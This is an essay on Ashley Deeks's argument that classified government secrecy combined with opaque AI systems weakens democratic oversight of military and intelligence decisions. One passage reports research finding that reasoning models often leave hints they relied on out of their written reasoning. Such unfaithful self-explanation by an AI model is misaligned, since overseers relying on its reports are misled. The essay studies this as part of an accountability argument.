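# Ashley Deeks on National Security AI and Democratic Accountability

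## Who Deeks is and what the double black box argument says

Ashley Deeks is an American law professor who writes about war, intelligence and government secrecy. Her book *The Double Black Box* (Oxford University Press, 2025) combines two familiar complaints, that governments make many of their security decisions in secret and that many AI systems produce predictions and recommendations even their designers struggle to explain. Deeks argues that when a military or an intelligence agency runs such a system inside a classified program, the people who check the government will have a harder job, and the officials in charge may not fully understand their own decisions. She calls this arrangement the "double black box." The tools, which she calls "national security AI," range from software that sorts intelligence to weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

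Deeks spent ten years in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, which advises American diplomats on international law. As assistant legal adviser for political-military affairs, she handled questions about conventional weapons, when states may use force, and the law governing the fight against al-Qaeda. In 2005 she was the legal adviser at the embassy in Baghdad while Iraqis negotiated their constitution. She joined the University of Virginia's law faculty in 2012, after two years as a fellow at Columbia. According to the author's note in the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*, she served in 2021 and 2022 as a White House associate counsel and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. She was a government lawyer for more than a decade, and much of her argument concerns what such lawyers can and cannot find out about secret programs.

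She told the story of the book in a UVA Law webinar while she was still writing it. She had been working on two subjects, the military and intelligence uses of AI and the trouble that secrecy makes for a democracy, and she came to see that they overlapped. Anyone who already worried about secret decisions had more to worry about once the people making them took up tools they could not interpret. A 2019 profile by UVA Law gives a less tidy history. Deeks had told colleagues over lunch that she wanted to write about AI in classified decisions, and they asked how much anyone knew about how officials justified such decisions in the first place, with or without software. So she wrote about that first. (The phrase "double black box" was already in "Predicting Enemies", her 2018 article on military algorithms.)

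### The outer box

The outer box is classification, which limits sensitive information to people with a clearance and a need to know it. Deeks accepts that a democracy needs some secrecy. Explaining a hostage rescue in advance, for example, would make it fail. But she worries that when few people can see what officials are doing, they don't have to test their ideas on critics and can hide blunders and illegal acts. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, she recalls the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She writes that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such an open-ended authorization to use force in Vietnam if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth.

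Secrecy also keeps people within the government from seeing each other's work, as Deeks explains in the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025). A Justice Department lawyer's clearance for a case about nuclear secrets does not give access to information about a counterterrorism operation overseas. Only a few very senior people can see whatever they want.

Congressional committees oversee secret national security activities, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews government applications for electronic surveillance. Deeks thinks both checks matter but neither is robust. In *The Double Black Box*, an essay published in Just Security before her book, she points to Congress's thin staffing, limited expertise and politics. Congress also relies on the executive branch for information, which the executive sometimes withholds. Judges mostly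 defer to the executive, and they can use doctrines such as the rule against deciding "political questions" to avoid ruling on the merits.

Deeks uses the term "secrecy surrogates" for actors like these, who can see some of what the government does in secret and can check it on the public's behalf. Her traditional surrogates also include executive branch lawyers, inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) and whistleblowers. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) added technology companies, states and localities, and foreign allies, but cautioned that these newer surrogates can restrain the executive only while it needs their cooperation.

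Deeks says that the surrogates, when they do their job, protect public law values, which she lists as legality, competence, accountability and the giving of reasons. The list varies a little from text to text (the webinar includes fairness), but the values always concern how a government acts, not what it should do. When her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, asked her why, she replied that in a polarized country, people who disagree about whether the government should develop a facial recognition tool might still agree that it should act lawfully and that officials should answer for their choices. This gives her argument a wide audience, but a lawful, competent and carefully justified program can still be a terrible idea, and judging it by these values would not reveal that.

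### Reasons that the public never reads

The last value on the list, giving reasons, needs the most defending because secret reasons seem to provide no check. Deeks argues in her 2020 article *Secret Reason-Giving* that much of the benefit comes from having to produce the reason. An official who must write one has to gather facts, compare alternatives and get the memo past other offices, some of which want a different outcome. Scholars tend to assume instead that reason-giving is worthwhile because it is public, as when judges write opinions and agencies publish justifications for their rules.

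Superiors read the reasons officials give for a decision, and so do the subordinates who have to carry it out and the lawyers at rival agencies, who have the strongest motive to find flaws. Allies read some of these reasons when Washington wants them to join an operation. Possible future readers also have some effect, because officials know that a later administration will inherit the archive and that secrets leak. A former CIA lawyer told Deeks that his reviews of covert action included "the Washington Post test", which meant considering how the American public would see the action if it came out.

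Giving reasons also constrains officials' later decisions. Deeks imagines a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with complete freedom to release wartime detainees. If he explains to the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA why he is releasing one prominent prisoner, they will expect the same result in the next similar case, and will object if he gives the opposite reason. Congress sometimes requires officials to give reasons by law. A president who delays telling the intelligence committees about a covert action must give them a reason, and since 2010 it must be in writing.

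Deeks claims only that secret reasons are better than no reasons, and concedes that public reasons are almost always better still. But she also thinks giving reasons matters more when decisions are secret. If an agency publishes a rule without justifying it, someone will sue, whereas people can't sue over clandestine military aid they haven't heard of.

Deeks reports serious failures of internal reason-giving, though. Officials relied for several years on secret Justice Department memos that approved harsh interrogation techniques. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials disbanded the Iraqi army and barred members of the Ba'ath Party from public office, and having to justify these decisions within the government did not stop them. Sometimes the reason is a formality, as when an official justifies classifying a document by citing "section 1.4(b)" of an executive order. Government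 lawyers may agree that a program is lawful without agreeing why. A bad secret reason can do more damage than no reason, because later officials treat it as precedent and no outsider can correct it. Deeks also notes that soldiers do not expect reasons from their superiors, so efforts to strengthen reason-giving will do the most good in agencies that include civilians. This limits how much such efforts can help with national security AI, since the armed forces will use so much of it.

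Deeks also considers written explanations insufficient, because she thinks giving reasons works when somebody can question them. When John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, replaced in-person briefings to Congress on election security with written updates, Deeks (2020) objected in *The Importance of Giving Reasons (Even in Secret)* that the committees had lost the chance to ask for more than he chose to write down.

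### The inner box

The inner box is the AI system, which Deeks explained in the webinar with a medical example. Programmers give a system 1,000 labeled lung images, half of them showing cancer. The system learns which features are associated with cancer, and the programmers then test it on 200 new images. She said such systems now do better than human doctors, though people cannot always tell which features the systems rely on. These systems are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the connections until the predictions improve. Nobody can point to a single node that represents terrorists in a system that scans drone footage, because the information is spread across many nodes.

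Explainable AI refers to methods that help people understand how a model reached a result. In the 2019 essay *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks sorts these methods by how closely they examine a model's inner workings. Designers can build a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, though it is often less accurate. For models that nobody can read, *exogenous* methods provide information without examining the inner workings. An agency might disclose what data it used, what the designers were aiming at and how the model did on new cases, or an auditor might check the outputs for bias. A person who wants to understand one particular decision can change the inputs, for example to see whether the system would still rate an offender high-risk if he were ten years older or had one fewer arrest.

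*Decompositional* methods try to lay out or replicate the model's own reasoning. The obvious way is to publish the source code, but this is usually unsatisfying because of how these systems learn and because most people cannot read code. A more useful approach is to fit a second, readable model to the inputs and outputs of the first. One team built a decision tree to approximate a black-box predictor of diabetes risk, and used it to see how factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence affected the predictions. Because the tree is only an approximation, its explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the original model.

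Deeks wanted judges to decide which of these methods the law should require, and she considered agency decisions and criminal sentencing. When an agency makes a rule or decides a case, courts already ask for a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. An agency that relied on an algorithm to predict a chemical's effects on human health, for example, may therefore have to show the court its data, type of model and error rate. In criminal sentencing, judges themselves use the software. Her main case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected that he could not assess the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial program that had labeled him a high risk to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required warnings about the program's limits in future reports. One justice wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant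 problem.

Deeks thinks judges' lack of expertise is part of what qualifies them to shape the rules on explaining AI. They see one concrete dispute at a time, can ask for an explanation suited to its audience, and can adapt as the technology changes. A statute would have to be general and might soon be out of date. She admits that rules made case by case are less predictable at first, and she is puzzled that courts had not already begun to insist on explanations.

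The plan has an obvious gap in national security, the subject of her later book. Judges can build rules case by case only if they get cases, and there they get few and defer in most of those. Deeks mentions asset freezes and applications to the surveillance court as possible openings for judges, but a missile strike will not lead to a case like *Loomis*.

In the 2025 interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Deeks also warned that a system can produce explanations that "may just simply be made up" and still make intuitive sense to a human. Research on language models supports her warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions, then checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39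 percent. A court or committee that took these explanations at face value would often have missed what drove the answer.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put the boxes together and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Security agencies make important decisions in secret, so the public depends on surrogates to check them.
2. Surrogates can check a decision only if they can find out what officials did and on what grounds.
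3. Machine learning systems give recommendations whose grounds are hard to recover, even for the people who build and use them.
4. Agencies are putting such systems into secret decisions, and competition with China and others will push them to continue.

**Therefore:** surrogates, and officials themselves, will have a harder time making sure that the government honors the public law values.

Technical progress could weaken the third premise more than the others. Deeks calls explainability an important piece of the book but thinks many of her concerns would remain after a partial fix. She is clearly right about some of them. Even with a perfect account of how a model weighs its inputs, a lawyer would still not know whether somebody had collected the training data illegally.

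When she wrote, she also assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as a person across nearly all tasks) was not imminent. In the webinar she said that if it came, "all bets are off". By 2025 she thought it would magnify the problem. The later view fits the argument better, since none of the four premises depends on the system being narrow.

On legality, Deeks says in the Miller Center excerpt that government lawyers will struggle to trace what data an agency's own scientists used to train a model, and will struggle more with a contractor's. They may not know what factors the model weighs, or even whether a treaty or statute written with a human in mind lets a machine make the judgment at all. She asks readers to imagine that the lawyers assessing the raid that killed Osama bin Laden had also had to account for AI tools that the Pentagon and the CIA had used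 to detect and target him. She does not develop the example further. A lawyer can ask an analyst why she thinks the man in the compound is bin Laden and what would change her mind, but would have to ask somebody else to explain an AI tool's probability score, and that person might not know.

Deeks gives a real example that did not involve AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and as a result misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Neural networks will not make it easier for lawyers to describe such tools accurately to a judge.

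Power also shifts from lawyers and policymakers to engineers. Deeks says that engineers embed values in a system when they choose its initial weights and decide which outcomes to prioritize. She is slightly off about the weights, since designers usually set a neural network's initial weights at random and training then overwrites them. The choices that matter are about data, labels, objectives and how many false alarms to tolerate. Engineers make these choices too, and a lawyer who arrives after the system is finished will have trouble seeing that they were choices.

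Competence suffers because so few people can tell a good tool from a bad one. A senior official who has handled covert actions for years knows roughly what a sound proposal looks like, but can't judge an AI model the same way. Deeks quotes the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, who met many officials willing to "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission finished in 2021, so this is weak evidence about officials now. Her structural argument has held up better. If junior staff and computer scientists propose the tools and only a handful of people can judge them, those few may talk one another into adopting a tool, and nobody above them will know enough to object.

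She also coins the phrase "double unaccountability". After an American drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm was involved, those who chose the data, trained the model, sold it or relied on it could also be at fault. Volvo has said it will accept responsibility for accidents its self-driving cars cause, but Deeks notes that few others have done anything similar. Contractors also fall outside the Freedom of Information Act, and the public rarely sees what is in their contracts.

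The excerpt covers reasons only briefly, but *Secret Reason-Giving* supplies the rest of the argument. An official who writes "the system recommended it" fills the space for a reason without giving one, much like an official who writes "section 1.4(b)". Leaks also become less effective. Deeks said in the webinar that anyone who reads a newspaper can understand a leaked memo, but the same isn't true of a leaked algorithm.

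### Are people any easier to read?

Human decisions are also opaque. John Zerilli and co-authors have argued that critics hold algorithms to a double standard by demanding transparency that human decision-makers do not offer either. Rozenshtein made a similar point to Deeks, saying that people constantly give false explanations of what they did, often without knowing that they are false. She agreed, but said that Congress can call in the secretary of the treasury, ask questions, and ask more if the answers seem unreasonable. She suggested, with an added "maybe," that this might be harder with a machine as the witness.

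The "maybe" is fair, because a model's decisions can be tested in a way that a cabinet secretary's can't. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a decision thousands of times with a single fact changed, which is the method Deeks recommended to judges in 2019. But unlike a model, a secretary has a career to lose, which is why giving reasons in secret could still constrain officials. And inside a classified program, the people with access to the model are mostly the people who wanted it. The double-standard objection is a good one against complaints about AI opacity alone, but it is much weaker once secrecy limits who can run the test.

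A more practical objection comes from Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about a talk Deeks gave in Australia. It argues that engineers can build systems that give reasons for their decisions, and that it is not that difficult to test whether an AI weapon is at least as reliable as a human operator. Chen's results are a reason to doubt the first claim. Testing would help a good deal with competence, provided that the tests resemble the battlefield and someone outside the program sees the results. It would not settle where the data came from or who is accountable for the remaining failures.

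### Is it new?

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reviewed the book for the website Lawfare in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Patel (2025) observes that others had already said that secrecy and AI opacity together make oversight hard, and Deeks does not claim to have invented either box. Patel credits Deeks with showing how oversight fails in practice, office by office. Members of Congress may not know what made an AI-powered weapon fail, how much autonomy it had, or that intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report. So they may not know which incidents to investigate, a problem that arises well before they need to understand the technology. Patel thinks the book amply demonstrates its central thesis, and most of her doubts concern the remedies.

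"Demonstrated" slightly overstates the evidence. The mechanisms are plausible, and Deeks knows the offices involved, but most of those in the published excerpt are forecasts. The real cases, Tonkin and the surveillance court, involve secrecy and ordinary technical confusion rather than AI. Deeks's thesis implies that outsiders would rarely hear of an AI failure inside a classified program. That is probably true, but it also conveniently accounts for the lack of AI cases.

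Some indirect evidence comes from less secret work. Patel notes that the Department of Homeland Security publishes inventories of some of its AI systems, under rules for systems outside national security. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. If the public cannot get a proper list of the AI systems an agency is allowed to discuss, there is little reason to expect the agency to be more open about the rest.

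## Algorithms in decisions to detain, target and use force

Years before the book, Deeks had studied particular decisions that armed forces might base partly on software. Her 2018 article *Predicting Enemies* noted that American courts and police departments already used algorithms to predict who was dangerous, and argued that the military would want to do the same. The article dealt with decision-support systems, which recommend an action and leave the decision to an officer, rather than with robots that fire on their own.

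### From bail hearings to military detention

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime. A risk-assessment algorithm makes this prediction using the records of earlier defendants. One research team trained one on more than 500,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on another 200,000 cases. Deeks reports the claim that judges using it could have cut crime by about 20 percent by changing which defendants they jailed, without jailing more people. Police departments make similar predictions. Chicago ranked about 1,400 people by their chance of being involved in a shooting, and a program called Beware gave people and addresses a threat level of red, yellow or green.

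Like judges deciding bail, armies may have to predict what detainees would do if released. They do not need to do this for prisoners of war, whom they can hold until the fighting ends. But under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern civilians only for "imperative reasons of security", and must review each case periodically, if possible every six months. The treaties on wars against armed groups do not require such reviews, though the United States set up review boards in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo. According to Deeks, American forces detained at least 150,000 people in Iraq and Afghanistan. She thinks that with good records on the tens of thousands of people it held and released in Iraq, the military might have built something like a bail algorithm and made better choices about whom to keep detaining.

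The analogy extends to patrols and targets. In 2006 the military used an algorithm in Iraq to predict where insurgents were planting bombs. Software that learns a neighborhood's normal traffic could flag a street that has suddenly emptied, and a program like Beware could color-code houses in a city where troops are fighting. Deeks had found no evidence that the military was studying police software, so much of this was a forecast. In a Lawfare post of the same name (2018), she pointed to COMPASS, a Pentagon research program meant to work out what an adversary intended to do and how.

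### Six problems, and a pastor

Deeks expected six problems: poor data, bias, opacity, weak oversight, automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation) and public distrust. Bail algorithms have these problems too, but she thought several would be worse in war.

An army at the start of a war knows little about the people it is fighting, and its soldiers have more urgent work than collecting data. A team in Iraq that tried to use big data against roadside bombs learned more from bombs that failed to explode than from those that exploded, so the government knew most about the least effective weapons. Reusing software can also be dangerous. Deeks cites a missile-defense program written for the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to treat every target as hostile. The military later used it at lower altitudes and shot down two friendly aircraft. Programmers may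 also misread their data. For example, carrying a gun is weak evidence that a man in Yemen is dangerous, because many men there carry one.

A detainee may never learn that an algorithm scored him. If he does, he will probably lack the language skills, technical help and access to a court that he would need to dispute the score. Deeks concludes that mistakes have milder consequences for the military than for the criminal justice system, but worse consequences for the people affected. She also worries that officers may ignore a correct recommendation because they cannot see the reasons for it, or accept a wrong one because they are overworked and short of time. The public may find it dehumanizing for a machine to help decide who is detained or killed.

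Deeks's best example comes from policing. A neighborhood pastor befriends a group of troubled young men with arrest records and tries to help them. Beware might label him red just because he spends so much time with them.

Suppose soldiers in a war zone detain a man like the pastor, a village cleric whose phone contains the numbers of a dozen insurgents because he has been persuading young men to leave the group and come home. An algorithm that counts contacts will score him the same as a recruiter with the same phone records, because the two men differ only in what they say on the calls, which the program doesn't have. The cleric stays in a cell, which is worse than the unwanted police attention the pastor may get. If the review board keeps holding everyone with contacts like his, the military will never find out what such people do when they are free, so it will have no data to correct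 the algorithm.

A fairly accurate algorithm would still flag many harmless people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 detainees would return to fighting if released, and that the algorithm flags 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the other 900. It would flag 90 people who would return to fighting and 90 who would not.

Deeks wrote about detention again in *Detaining by Algorithm*, a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She warned of a "portability trap", Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors' term for the harm that can come from moving an algorithm from one social setting to another. An American conviction rests on substantial evidence that the government had to produce, whereas a "threat" label in a military file has probably been tested much less.

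Several people had also told Deeks that detention algorithms are unfair because they judge a person by what others have done. This is also a legal objection, because the law of armed conflict (the international rules on how wars are fought) lets a state detain someone only for his own activities. Deeks replied that if an algorithm predicts better than people do, we might still want to use it, and that it will sometimes recommend release. She also expected officers to make the final decision, so that they could consider things the program misses, such as remorse. She added that judges who say they look only at the person in front of them surely draw on their experience of earlier defendants.

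The point about judges is a good one, but it shows only that people do the same thing, not that it is lawful. The officer's discretion is a weaker safeguard if automation bias is as strong as Deeks fears. Better predictions on average do not answer the legal objection, because a program can be right about most people who share eight characteristics without anyone having learned what this man did. Near the end of the post, she asks a more promising question, which is whether the military should release anyone the algorithm ranks as a low threat unless an official makes a compelling case for holding him. If officials used the ranking only to release people, the cleric would be no worse off than he is now.

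### The case for openness

Her remedy in *Predicting Enemies* was for the military to explain itself early, a lesson she took from the years after September 11. The government had secretly moved detainees between countries, held some in CIA prisons and used harsh interrogation techniques. Leaks, lawsuits and hobbyists who tracked aircraft helped expose these programs. Deeks argues that the secrecy made criticism harsher and reduced cooperation from allies. Officials in George W. Bush's second term and under Barack Obama then began to explain their legal theories in speeches. The Obama administration also published its policy on targeted killing away from battlefields, which required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

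Deeks wanted the same "strategic transparency" for algorithms. The military would explain why it uses them, which laws apply, how it tests the data and how it trains people to resist automation bias, but would keep the code and operations secret. This would let allies and outside computer scientists offer corrections, and answer some objections from Congress and the courts before they became entrenched.

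Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor who once worked with Deeks at the State Department, reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend recent legal work. She found Deeks persuasive on the problems and thought strategic transparency achievable, but "likely still insufficient" to cure them all. That seems right, since Deeks concedes that outsiders might not be able to check whether the military had avoided biased data. Deeks's history also covers only secret programs that became public, so it will do little to warn officials who expect theirs to stay secret.

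### Deciding whether to go to war

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) examines a larger decision, whether a state should resort to force at all. The law on the use of force allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Many states and scholars accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when it has no time to deliberate and no other choice. Some would let it act in the "last feasible window of opportunity". Both views require the state to forecast an attack, unlike the view that it must wait for one to occur.

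An algorithm might estimate the chance that troop movements will end in an invasion. It could also compare the damage a state would suffer by waiting with the damage it would cause by striking an enemy that was never going to attack. Once force is necessary, it must also be proportionate, meaning no more than it takes to defeat the attack or threat. Here an algorithm might predict that hitting one command center would stop the attack more effectively than hitting a missile site.

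Deeks and her co-authors see serious problems with using machine learning to forecast attacks. Machine learning finds correlations in past cases, but states have suffered relatively few recognized armed attacks since 1945, and those differ enormously. Governments also bluff, as when Iraq moved troops toward the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s. An enemy who knows about the algorithm can feed it fake communications, or route a cyberattack through a third country to provoke a war between two others. And because governments disagree about when self-defense is lawful, each would train its program on examples that fit its own view, so a cautious state and an aggressive one could get different answers from the same satellite pictures.

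Deeks and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government handing a computer the final decision to go to war. They worry more about a president who relies on several algorithms, each using the output of the one before, so that a small error in the first grows along the way. A leader would also be afraid to overrule the machine, because ignoring a correct warning could mean losing a city. Other states and the public will not accept "the computer told us to" as a reason for going to war. The state remains legally responsible for what its algorithms do, just as it is for the acts of its soldiers.

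Their precautions are mostly sensible engineering and management. States should test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, involve international lawyers in the design, and make sure that users know how accurate each system is. A system that predicts a 90 percent chance of attack should also show the evidence behind the number, such as satellite images of weapons stockpiles, so that leaders can add what they know and notice what is missing. But these precautions don't solve the shortage of past armed attacks to learn from. When predicting whether a particular country will invade, that shortage may be a better reason for restraint than any of the legal problems.

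### How two cyber tools could start a conflict

Cyber defense is different because an attack may move faster than people can respond. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes an American tool that inspects three million packets of data per second to block attacks on an unclassified Pentagon network. A tool that only blocks intruders is unlikely to start a war. The danger comes from tools that leave their own network and hit back, which the National Security Agency has reportedly tried to develop. Put together, the mechanisms she describes could work like this:

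1. Country C attacks country A's military network, but routes the attack through computers in country B.
2. A's defensive tool traces the attack to B and automatically disables the computers there. The damage spreads further than the programmers expected.
3. B's tool detects an attack from A and retaliates. Neither tool has a good way to signal that it means to stop.
4. The two programs interact in ways that nobody planned, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes, and cause physical damage.
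5. The damage is serious enough to count as an armed attack. The victim now has a legal right to defend itself, and it may use missiles.

All five steps could happen before anyone had briefed a president. Some scholars think such fears are overblown, since cyber exchanges have rarely escalated and a government that wants to retaliate often lacks a suitable way into the enemy's systems. Deeks replies that autonomous tools may weaken this second constraint by finding a way in faster and with less human preparation. But her scenario depends on several things going wrong, and she acknowledged in 2020 that fully autonomous offensive systems might still be speculative.

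Congress would have little chance to intervene in a cyber exchange. Executive branch lawyers say the president needs its advance approval only for "war in a constitutional sense", which they judge by the scale and circumstances of a troop deployment. A cyber exchange would almost never qualify. A 2018 statute authorizes cyber operations against sustained attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. It may limit automatic retaliation, because the president and the secretary of defense must first determine who is responsible. The military must also report certain cyber operations to the defense committees within 48 hours, but the exchange could have escalated a long way by then. The important decision therefore comes much earlier, when officials approve the tool and set its limits. Congress may not know enough to take part in that decision. It struggled for months to see the classified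 presidential policy on approving offensive cyber operations.

Deeks and her co-authors had proposed a limit that would break this chain at the second step. Under it, an automatic response would do only the minimum needed to stop the attack, and would alert a human. Political and military leaders would decide on anything further.

### Can programmers encode the law?

Both the detention software and the cyber tools would work better if they took account of the law. Tax software shows that programmers can encode some legal rules, but the rules on targeting are much harder. Under the law of armed conflict, proportionality means that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". (This is a different test from proportionality in self-defense, which limits the response as a whole.) Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge before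 enemy tanks cross it, and expects the strike to kill four civilians. A program might estimate the deaths and how long the strike would delay the tanks, but it has no standard for weighing one against the other, and lawyers have not agreed on one.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the same mismatch, in that AI needs clearer parameters than current law supplies. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the institute in The Hague, goes further and concludes that AI is unfit to assess proportionality because somebody has to weigh human lives against military gain. The issue is still open, though, as Woodcock also co-wrote a 2022 Asser Institute working paper that presented a computational model for weighing the two.

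In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Deeks (2020) proposes a system that engineers could build without solving this problem. First, lawyers and programmers identify the legal rule and the facts that bear on it. They then train an algorithm on past cases to predict something relevant to the rule. Finally, a military lawyer applies the law, using the prediction as evidence. In her 2022 summary for the Lieber Institute at West Point, Deeks suggests that the system show only high-confidence recommendations.

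This plan is modest and plausible, and some of its benefits would come even if the algorithm worked badly. Agencies would have to agree in advance on which law applies and which facts matter, and the State and Justice Departments might get a say before a Pentagon operation was under way. Officers might also have to explain more clearly how they make these judgments without a computer. But Deeks's example of a program that predicts whether someone is an "imperative threat to security" uses a person's associations, tribal relationships and communications networks, which are the same facts that would count against the cleric. A lawyer at the last step would have to know to ask about him. Deeks would keep lawyers involved "at least until war becomes 'hyperwar'", meaning too fast for people, which is a large exception because speed is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

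### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

The question of whether AI could be more lawful than people came up in Deeks's 2025 interview with Rozenshtein, and her earlier articles leave open the possibility. She wrote in 2018 that a good detention algorithm might avoid human biases and take account of more of the government's data. With Lubell and Murray, she added that a well-designed algorithm could explain a decision better than an official who cites "intuition". These are reasons to compare people and software task by task. A program might be better than a tired sergeant at recognizing an ambulance, but that would not make it right to let the program decide how many deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a bridge.

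The question is most pressing for autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets once activated. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Predicting Enemies*, Deeks read it as a signal that the United States meant to keep a "man in the loop" for most military decisions, and praised it as an example of openness. That reading is generous, because the quoted words do not require a person to approve each attack. Patel's review of the book also complains that the directive never defines "appropriate". A commander who chooses the area and the hour, then lets the weapon choose the targets, could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment.

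Deeks has been more critical of a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", which is popular with critics of these weapons. She and her co-authors called it "deceptively alluring but substantively vague and unhelpful". The same could be said of "appropriate". Their article offers a more useful test, at least for automated defenses. They argue that nobody can predict every step such a system will take, but that a state might still insist on confidence that whatever the system does will be lawful. For a weapon, this would shift the debate from wording to testing. The directive does not help with the escalation problem, because the 2012 version exempted autonomous systems for cyber operations.

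Deeks predicted that software advising on targets would reach the battlefield well before armies relied on fully autonomous weapons, and by 2026 this had happened. Press reports described American forces using AI in the war with Iran to sort intelligence and help identify targets, which is close to what she described in 2018. The reports concern targeting, so they are not evidence about her forecast on detention. Critics have also alleged that AI contributed to civilian deaths in the war, but the use of AI in a campaign does not prove this. To establish it for a particular strike, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what data it used and whether the officer who approved the strike relied on it, and most of those records would be classified.

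## What Congress, the courts and the executive could do

Some members of Congress have clearance to see records like these, and Deeks's main proposals are meant to ensure that they see them. She borrows from the law on covert action, which governs secret American activity to influence events abroad.

### The covert action model

Before the CIA secretly arms a rebel group, for example, the president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, he can approve the operation first and sign the finding within 48 hours. The finding names the agencies involved. It cannot approve an operation that has already happened, or authorize anyone to violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The president generally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation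 starts, though in extraordinary cases he may tell only eight congressional leaders. He must then keep the committees informed. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The committees cannot veto an operation, but they can object to it, and Congress can cut off its funding.

Congress developed this system after two scandals. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and in the 1980s Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The statute does not apply to traditional military activities, so much of what the Pentagon does with AI falls outside it.

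*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) proposed a law for high-risk AI similar to the one governing covert action. The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency could use a high-risk tool. The determination would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that the tool was lawful and necessary for national security and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Certain congressional committees would be told soon after the president signed, and later be told of significant failures and changes in use. Deeks also suggested banning uses likely to influence American politics or media, which could cover a deepfake made for a foreign audience that then spread in the United States.

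Her highest-risk tools are those that could:

- start an armed conflict or use nuclear weapons autonomously
- start using physical force autonomously
- lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people
- cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

If a presidential signature proved too slow, cabinet officials could sign for their own agencies. Under either version, Deeks expects the executive to set up a group of lawyers from several agencies to review the drafts, as past administrations have done for covert action. This review may be the most useful effect of the proposal, because the lawyers would see the tool before anyone used it. Congress might not see it beforehand, because Deeks asks for notice shortly after the signature, which could be too late for a cyber tool that can start a conflict in minutes.

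If Congress can't agree on such a law, Deeks argues in her Just Security essay, it should at least require reports on national security AI. She lists existing models, including the reports on offensive cyber operations and the annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance. Another is the War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 48 hours to notify Congress after sending forces into hostilities without its authorization. The resolution also requires the president to withdraw them within 60 or 90 days unless Congress approves, but Deeks borrows only the reporting. A reporting requirement would be easier to pass than the full statute. Congress would learn what an agency had done, but it would lose the statute's best feature, the requirement that a senior official decide beforehand that the tool is worth the risk and sign off on it.

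### A targeting system that runs all day

Patel objects that the covert action and war powers models are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to choose which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about.

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting, is a good test of what the three branches could do. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the military has used it in targeting since at least 2019. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

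Deeks's proposed statute might not cover Maven. Her list includes tools that lead directly to detention, but it includes tools for using force only if they act autonomously, and people approve Maven's targets. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that Maven is exempt. Deeks also gives a broader test, a "significant risk of loss of life", which Maven would clearly meet, but Congress would need to put that test in the statute.

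If the president signed a determination for Maven, Patel's objection would be weaker at that stage than it first appears. The determination would approve the tool rather than each strike, so it wouldn't matter that the tool never stopped running. Covert action findings can also cover programs that last for years, such as the CIA's arming of Afghan rebels in the 1980s.

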